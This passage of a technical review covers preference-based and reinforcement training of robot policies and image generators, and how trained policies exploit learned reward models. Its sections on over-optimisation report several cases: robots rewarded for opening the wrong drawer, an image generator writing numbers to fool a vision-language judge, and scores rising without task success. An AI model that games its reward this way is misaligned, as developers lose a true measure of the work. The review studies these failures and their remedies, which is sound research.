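Related methods differ mainly in the value function. In their survey of robot reward models, Liang, Lin and colleagues describe Robo-ValueRL, which also uses earlier images. This can help when the current image doesn't show what has already happened. ViVa (2026) turns a video generator into a value function, and RISE applies values to futures that a world model predicts.

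### Preference optimisation without matched pairs

Some VLAs divide each movement into small ranges, assign each range a token, and output these tokens as a language model outputs words. These models give exact probabilities, so DPO should in principle work on them. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two obstacles.

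The first is the lack of matched pairs, since a robot can't easily try two actions from exactly the same situation. Their method, HAPO, therefore judges each action separately. A person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. The method treats the ten actions before the takeover as undesirable and the others, including the person's own, as desirable. Each action then contributes a value to the training objective:

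$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(r - z_0) & \text{for a desirable action} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{for an undesirable action} \end{cases} \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}$$

where $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights. Training maximises the average value. Suppose that $z_0$ is 0.1 and both weights are 1. Doubling the probability of a good correction raises its value from 0.48 to 0.64. Halving the probability of a bad action raises its value from 0.52 to 0.69. This form of loss comes from KTO, a method for language models that need only a good-or-bad label for each output.

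The second obstacle, which also arises with Rex-Omni's box coordinates, is that token probabilities alone don't distinguish a near miss from a large error. HAPO converts the predicted token back into a movement and measures its distance from the recorded one. It then gives more weight to good actions that are still far from the policy's predictions and to bad actions that are still close to them.

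Xia and colleagues started with OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA. For each of four simulated tasks, they used 300 demonstrations and 50 attempts with human intervention. They also trained a real robot to fit a square piece over a stick, using 100 demonstrations and 20 attempts with intervention. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Training | Simulation, average | Real robot, usual scene | Stick moved | New background | New stick colour |
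|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 40.5 | 65 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Imitation including corrections | 39.0 | 65 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Preferences between whole attempts | 41.5 | 75 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| HAPO | 48.0 | 85 | 55 | 30 | 55 |

Imitating the corrections didn't help on average, although they were good examples. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the difference between corrections and ordinary demonstrations, which makes the two hard to combine with a plain imitation objective. HAPO's advantage may come partly from keeping the model close to the reference model. To test for forgetting, they fine-tuned the model on altered simulated scenes and then retested it on the original tasks. The average success rate fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with imitation but rose to 45.3% with HAPO.

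The gains are consistent but rest on few trials. On the real robot in its usual scene, the rise from 65% to 85% was four more successes in 20 attempts. KTO without the special weights averaged 43.5% in simulation, so the weighting accounts for somewhat more than half of the gain over the original policy.

DPO averaged 37.0%, below the original policy. But Xia and colleagues created DPO's rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's own actions. These noisy actions don't look much like a robot's real mistakes, so the low score reflects the artificial pairs more than DPO itself.

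HAPO's labels also depend on how quickly the person reacts. HAPO penalises only the ten actions just before a rescue, and the real robot acted 20 times a second, so those actions cover half a second. If a poor grasp causes a drop three seconds later, HAPO treats the grasp as desirable. RECAP's value function can in principle detect the poor grasp, but it must first learn from many labelled episodes. Xia and colleagues also tested HAPO only on VLAs that output tokens, and its formula would need an approximation for a flow model.

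GRAPE (2024) stays closer to the language-model method. It applies DPO to whole attempts, raising the probability of the actions in a better attempt and lowering the probability of those in a worse one. This brings back the credit problem of judging whole episodes. The table's row for whole attempts shows results for Xia and colleagues' version of the method, which chooses attempts according to when the person intervened. This version helped on the real robot but hardly at all in simulation.

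Descriptions differ on whether GRAPE uses human feedback. Amin and colleagues say that it learns from human preferences, but Liang, Lin and colleagues say in their survey that it ranks attempts automatically, using the policy's own probabilities, success and a cost based on key points in the scene. If the survey's more detailed account is right, GRAPE takes its optimisation method from language models but doesn't use human judges.

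### Reward models for any task

RECAP needs new success labels for each task. A general reward model could instead use the video and the instruction to judge any recording. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built one from a 4-billion-parameter VLM. They trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. The collection includes simulations and many failed attempts.

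For each video frame, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

The progress labels come from elapsed time. In a successful demonstration shortened to eight frames, the fourth frame gets a progress of 0.5 and the last gets 1. This doesn't work for failed attempts, in which a robot may advance, drop the object and start again. The team therefore uses failures mainly in comparisons, which a program creates in three ways:

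- It pairs a better attempt with a worse one at the same task, such as a demonstration with a failure.
- It pairs recordings of two different tasks and keeps only one of the instructions, so the recording that matches it wins.
- It plays part of a successful recording backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and pairs this with the normal version.

Both videos have eight frames so that the model can't use length as a clue. To test the value of the comparisons, the team used 976 new recordings from three institutions and measured how well the final scores ranked attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which ranges from −1 (every pair in the wrong order) to 1 (every pair in the right order). Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons that excluded failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and including the failures raised it to 0.64.

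Robometer also worked as a reward on a real robot. The team used it to improve an earlier Physical Intelligence model, $\pi_0$, with DSRL, a method that leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small policy to choose the starting noise from which the VLA generates its movements. Within 45 minutes, the success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85%, and people only had to reset the scene. With RoboReward, another general reward model, it rose to 55%. RoboReward often gave the full reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, but the gap is large.

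RoboReward grades an episode from 1 to 5. Its developers created failures for the training data by having other VLMs write instructions that didn't match the recording. If a robot picks up a cup, for example, the instruction "pick up the spoon" turns a success into a failure. The developers also cut recordings short to teach the model to give partial credit.

Very little of the supervision for either model comes from people judging a robot's behaviour. People operated robots for demonstrations, but rules or other models supplied most of the labels. For Robometer, the researchers also watched ten recordings from each data source to find when the task ended, since operators often keep recording after they finish. Nobody compared pairs of videos specifically for Robometer's training.

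Both models use some direct human judgments from RoboArena, a project in which people compare robot policies in double-blind trials and write critiques. The evaluators don't know which policy is controlling the robot, so a developer's reputation can't influence their verdict. RoboArena combines the comparisons into a ranking of policies, much as Arena does for image generators, but it covers only one robot set-up, built around a Franka arm. RoboReward was trained on some of RoboArena's evaluations, and Robometer used its partial-progress scores. RoboArena's recordings are especially useful because they contain mistakes made by real policies, which reversed videos and mismatched instructions can only imitate.

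### Testing the judges on real episodes

A reward model trained on elapsed time may learn to give higher scores simply because an episode has run longer. Liang, Lin and colleagues designed their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, to detect this. Its 1,117 videos show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. Annotators marked, frame by frame, when the robot completed part of a task, failed at it or undid earlier work. A program turned these marks into a score for the true state of the task. This score falls at least once in more than half of the episodes.

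The team tested 27 evaluators, including general VLMs and models made for robotics, and the table shows some of them. The first column measures how closely the scores follow elapsed time in successful episodes, and the second measures how well the final scores rank attempts at the same task. The last two columns concern falls, which are moments when the robot lost progress on the task.

| Evaluator | Match with elapsed time | Ranking of final results ($\tau$) | Real falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
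|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

The final scores were good enough to rank episodes. When GPT-6.1 Sol or Flora-Rewarder scored the attempts, the highest-scoring attempt was the most complete in at least three-quarters of cases, compared with less than half for a random choice. Robometer and RoboReward were also useful for selecting data, since the top-scoring tenth of episodes under each contained about twice as many full successes as a random tenth would.

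The step-by-step scores were much less reliable. RoboReward detected only 4% of falls, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. Flora-Rewarder detected nearly half, but only about one in six of the falls it reported was real. Robo-ValueRL, the value function that also takes earlier images as input, detected 53% of falls, but only 11% of those it reported were real. The test is partly unfair to value functions, because an expected return can rightly stay high after a mistake the robot will easily repair.

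In one episode, a robot putting books on a shelf knocked the whole shelf over, which undid all its progress. Five of the nine evaluators shown for this episode lowered their scores, but two ended with higher scores than before the accident. Wrong placements were harder to detect than drops, because putting a cup on the wrong plate looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction.

The common test of whether scores rise during successful demonstrations misses these faults, because scores that tracked only elapsed time would pass it perfectly. In Robometer's experiments, adding comparisons and failures to the training data greatly improved the model's ranking of attempts, but the match between its scores and elapsed time stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 with or without them.

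Poor camera views made the scores worse, and no evaluator could flag a missing view. Most evaluators that compared two frames at a time reported progress even when the camera showed nothing of the task. Extra cameras helped some models. The 4-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine 2.0, for example, improved from 0.48 with one camera to 0.57 with several on a combined accuracy measure for rises and falls. By contrast, people labelling RECAP's episodes can walk around the table or say they aren't sure.

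The effect of these faults depends on how developers use the scores. To choose good episodes for further training, they need only a roughly correct ranking, which the better evaluators provide. Using the score as a reward at every moment is riskier, because the policy will repeat any movement that raises the score, even if it doesn't advance the task. In the CriticHack experiments, which Liang, Lin and colleagues cite, training against a fixed reward model could increase attempts on the wrong object as well as successes.

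## When the learned reward is optimised too far

Training optimises against a reward model much more strongly than choosing the best of a few finished attempts does, because every update moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake. Researchers first measured the resulting over-optimisation in text.

### The curve in text

Tracking real quality throughout training takes more human judgments than most teams can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a model in place of people. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against the smaller models, and watched the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed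 the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4. The gold score peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1 = 1.5$, at a $d$ of about 4.5 and a KL divergence of about 20. Its value there is $4.48 \times (1 - 0.4 \times 1.5) \approx 1.8$. It falls to 1.3 at $d = 8$ and returns to zero, its level before training, at $d = 12.2$, while the smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout.

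Larger reward models and more comparisons both allowed more improvement before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance from their starting point. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since fitted a scaling law that includes the amount of preference data. It explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters.

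Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves with the same spread. Outputs that score two points above average will then be, on average, one point better in true quality. Half of the gain in score comes from noise, but quality never declines. Gao and colleagues conclude that another kind of error must also contribute, such as misjudging outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

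Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. None of these curves is based on people's judgments, so they are better evidence of the curve's shape than of the point at which a human reader would notice the problem.

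### Pictures: strong colours and less variety

The oversaturated colours in Fan and colleagues' experiments and the nearly identical pictures in Clark and colleagues' are typical signs of over-optimisation in image generators. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) also reports that training on HPS v2 produced oversaturated pictures.

An image generator can also exploit a judge model's ability to read. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals and used a vision-language model to check the images. The generator learned to produce text resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals, and the vision-language model accepted it.

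In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a flow model with *Flow-GRPO* and tracked both the learned score being optimised and a "gold" score used to measure real quality. The learned score rose throughout, but the gold score soon began to fall steadily. In their example pictures, the over-optimised generator had also lost variety, fine detail and some of its ability to follow the prompt.

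A generator can lose variety even with a good reward model. The reward model usually scores each picture on its own, so varied pictures earn no extra reward. Suppose a generator initially draws dogs in ten poses equally often, and one pose scores 0.1 higher than the rest. Under the KL-penalised objective with a $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal policy uses that pose 23% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.02, the figure is 94%. Each picture may still be good, so evaluators have to look at many pictures made from the same prompt to detect the loss.

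Reinforcement learning can also make an image generator worse at types of request that the training prompts leave out. *Lens* (2026), a technical report on a Microsoft image generator, found that the prompts had to cover the original training data to prevent this, so the team built its prompt set from a taxonomy of subjects.

### Robots: the right action on the wrong object

Over-optimisation can be as obvious in robots as in text. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because the model often output "yes" too early. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini fail as robot rewards mainly because the robot discovers behaviour that these models score as progress but that doesn't solve the task.

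Over-optimisation is harder to notice when the robot really does improve. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward was Robometer's estimate of whether the robot had succeeded, based on eight video frames. Opening the upper drawer instead counted as a wrong-object failure. For comparison, they trained other copies of the policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then ran both sets of policies on a real arm without further training. The table gives percentages of attempts.

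| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

In simulation, all five training runs with Robometer raised both successes and wrong-drawer failures. RoboReward-8B, another general reward model, had the same effect. A developer watching only the success rate would conclude that Robometer had worked. The real-robot evidence is less precise. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures comes from 120 trials per reward, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points.

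The usual accuracy test would not have revealed this problem either. For a randomly chosen success and failure among the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, this falls to 54%, close to chance. Most of the starting policy's failures accomplished very little and Robometer scored them low, so these easy cases largely determined the overall figure.

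Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same exact solution of the KL-penalised objective from which DPO starts. It multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, so under gentle optimisation an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{outcome}\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,r\,]$$

Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 overall, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures would become less common. The measured rates were 27% and 25%. Wrong-drawer failures could increase even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes on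 average, because it scored them much higher than the other failures.

The rule also correctly predicted where a second task would go wrong. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. Luo and colleagues compared the scores for those two outcomes in three arrangements of the cubes and predicted trouble in only one. After training, wrong-object stacks had risen from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

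### Behaviour that the reward models overrate

Reward models overrate several kinds of mistake, including choosing the wrong object. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three robot reward models with people's scores from RoboArena's blind trials of robot policies. When people had scored two recordings differently, the models preferred the one people had scored higher in 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but in only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%.

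In one of their examples, a robot lifted a lid and put it on the table as instructed, but knocked the lid against a bowl it had been told to avoid. All three models gave the attempt high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate, and the scores from two of the models kept rising as the nuts fell.

Tian and colleagues scored existing recordings and did not train a policy on any of the rewards, so their results show only which mistakes training could reinforce. Under the condition that Luo and colleagues identified, training is likely to reinforce a spill with visible progress when the robot mostly fails, because the spill will usually score above the average attempt. If the robot already pours cleanly most of the time, the same spill may score below average, and training would then make it rarer.

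### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty, the standard remedy, restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. In Gao and colleagues' text experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. The penalty acted like stopping training early, and it widened the gap between the learned score and the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Wang and colleagues note that a heavy penalty on an image generator slows improvement in both real quality and the learned score.

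The robot results suggest a more basic limit of the KL penalty. The exact solution already includes this penalty and still predicts more wrong-drawer failures. A larger $\beta$ reduces the increase but doesn't reverse it as long as those failures score above average. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, wrong-drawer failures grew with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint.

PPO and GRPO have a second safeguard, the limit on how much one update can change a probability. Wang and colleagues found that it works unevenly in flow models because each denoising step follows a bell curve. Suppose that an update moves the mean of a step by $\Delta\mu$, the step's noise has a standard deviation of $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is the random draw that produced the sample. The ratio $\rho$ of new to old probability then satisfies

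$$\log \rho = -\frac{\Delta\mu^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\Delta\mu\,\varepsilon}{s}$$

The second term is as often positive as negative, but the first is always negative, so the ratio is usually below 1. If the mean of one number in the picture moves by 0.1, the first term is only −0.02 at a noisy early step with $s = 0.5$, but −0.5 at a late step with $s = 0.1$. With the 20% limit that is usual for text, about 61% of samples at the late step would fall below the lower limit, which restrains updates away from bad pictures. Over-optimisation begins with updates towards pictures that the reward model likes. The upper limit restrains these updates, but only 25% of samples would exceed it, so the safeguard is weakest there.

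GRPO-Guard removes the first term and multiplies the rest by $s$:

$$\log \hat\rho = s\left(\log \rho + \frac{\Delta\mu^2}{2s^2}\right) = -\Delta\mu\,\varepsilon$$

The two limits now apply equally often, and equally at early and late steps. The method also evens out the size of the updates, since late steps otherwise dominate. At a similar learned score, the gold score held steady with GRPO-Guard but fell with *Flow-GRPO*. Training was about as fast as without a KL penalty. The correction should add little computation, as it only rescales numbers training has already computed. But it can't distinguish a real improvement from a mistake in the reward model, so it will not stop a generator from slowly learning something the reward model consistently overrates.

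### Changing what the reward measures

*Pref-GRPO* replaces scores with comparisons to stop GRPO from inflating tiny score gaps, the weakness that Sun and colleagues illustrated. A judge compares the pictures in a group two at a time, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The reward therefore reflects only the order of the pictures, regardless of the size of the score gaps.

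The remedy depends on the judge ranking the pictures correctly. If four pictures are nearly identical but the judge always ranks them in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO's formula converts these to the same advantages as the tiny score gaps in Sun and colleagues' example. Comparisons also take more computation. A group of eight pictures needs eight scores but 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel the order bias that Huang and colleagues measured.

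Using several rewards at once makes exploitation harder because an output has to satisfy all of them. In Ban and colleagues' experiments, adding two checklists to the preference score raised the generator's win rate by about 14 percentage points under both automatic judges. If the rewards are simply added together, however, a high score for beauty can make up for a missing object. The prompt-matching reward that Xu and colleagues built for Alibaba's image generator reduces such trade-offs within its own score by keeping the score low when a picture fails the most important requirements, such as the right objects in the right number, however well it does on the others.

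Each extra reward requires another evaluation of every output, and combining rewards helps only if they don't share the same errors. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both scored attempts on the wrong drawer well above the average attempt, so adding their scores together would not have solved the problem.

Luo and colleagues' own remedy uses the simulator to return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position after each attempt. It then renders the video frames again and has Robometer score the new version, in which a robot that opened the upper drawer appears to have accomplished nothing. On the drawer task, training with this reward raised success to about 31% and left wrong-drawer failures at 16%, nearly the same as training on the simulator's record. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained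 on Robometer's ordinary scores. The method requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, but no human labels. Simply withholding the reward whenever another drawer moved did not work, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

### Collecting new judgments

The remedy closest to the original method is to keep collecting human judgments of the policy's latest behaviour and updating the reward model with them, as Christiano and colleagues did with their Atari agents. New judgments help because the policy makes mistakes during training that are missing from the reward model's existing data.

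The judgments used to train reward models for robots have to include failures. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) found that reward models fine-tuned only on successful attempts were 26% less accurate at telling successes from failures than those fine-tuned on both. Tian and colleagues tested adding examples of failure to a vision-language model's prompt instead of retraining it. Written descriptions of the failures barely helped, but descriptions with videos raised agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, the model also needed an example of how the score should change from moment to moment, which raised agreement by about 10%. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

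If people had to judge everything a policy does, there would be no reason to have a reward model. One of Luo and colleagues' training runs contained 5,040 attempts, which would take 42 hours to label if a person needed 30 seconds to watch and label each one. They propose labelling only the starting policy's attempts. Their studies had 120 to 512 of these, which would take one to just over four hours at the same rate. The developer then checks whether the reward model scores any kind of failure above the attempts it competes with. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although they made two of them after training. The test can find only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label, and it can't detect behaviour that first appears during training.

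### Is the problem worse outside text?

The output of an image generator or robot can change by tiny amounts in many directions at once, which gives training more ways to raise a score without improving anything people care about. Methods that use reward gradients tend to over-optimise sooner, because the gradients specify exactly which small changes raise the score. Wang and colleagues raise a further concern, that the limit on updates that developers borrowed from language models becomes lopsided when each step follows a Gaussian distribution.

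Rewards learned for text can be exploited too. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising model learned to copy whole sentences because labellers liked them. In the 2024 study of DPO, correcting for answer length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. There is also no common scale for comparing the fields, because a KL divergence of 20 doesn't mean the same thing for a paragraph, a picture and a robot's movements.

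Mistakes may be easier to catch outside text. Anyone can see that a picture has garish colours, whereas exposing a false statement in fluent prose can take research. A sensor can often record whether a robot has succeeded, and a developer who can set this up easily may not need a learned reward at all. But these checks cover only what they were designed to measure. A single attractive picture doesn't reveal a loss of variety, and in Luo and colleagues' experiment, a sensor on the middle drawer would have recorded every success but not that the robot was opening the upper drawer more often.

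Image generators probably over-optimise faster than language models do, but people can usually spot the decline in a batch of pictures and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Over-optimisation is harder to manage in robots because their reward models are trained on few real failures, a mistake can break something, and checking the results means running the robot again. In their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a policy is optimised against a reward, the more faithful that reward needs to be to the task. They recommend using today's reward models first to filter data and choose between candidate actions, and leaving full policy training until last.
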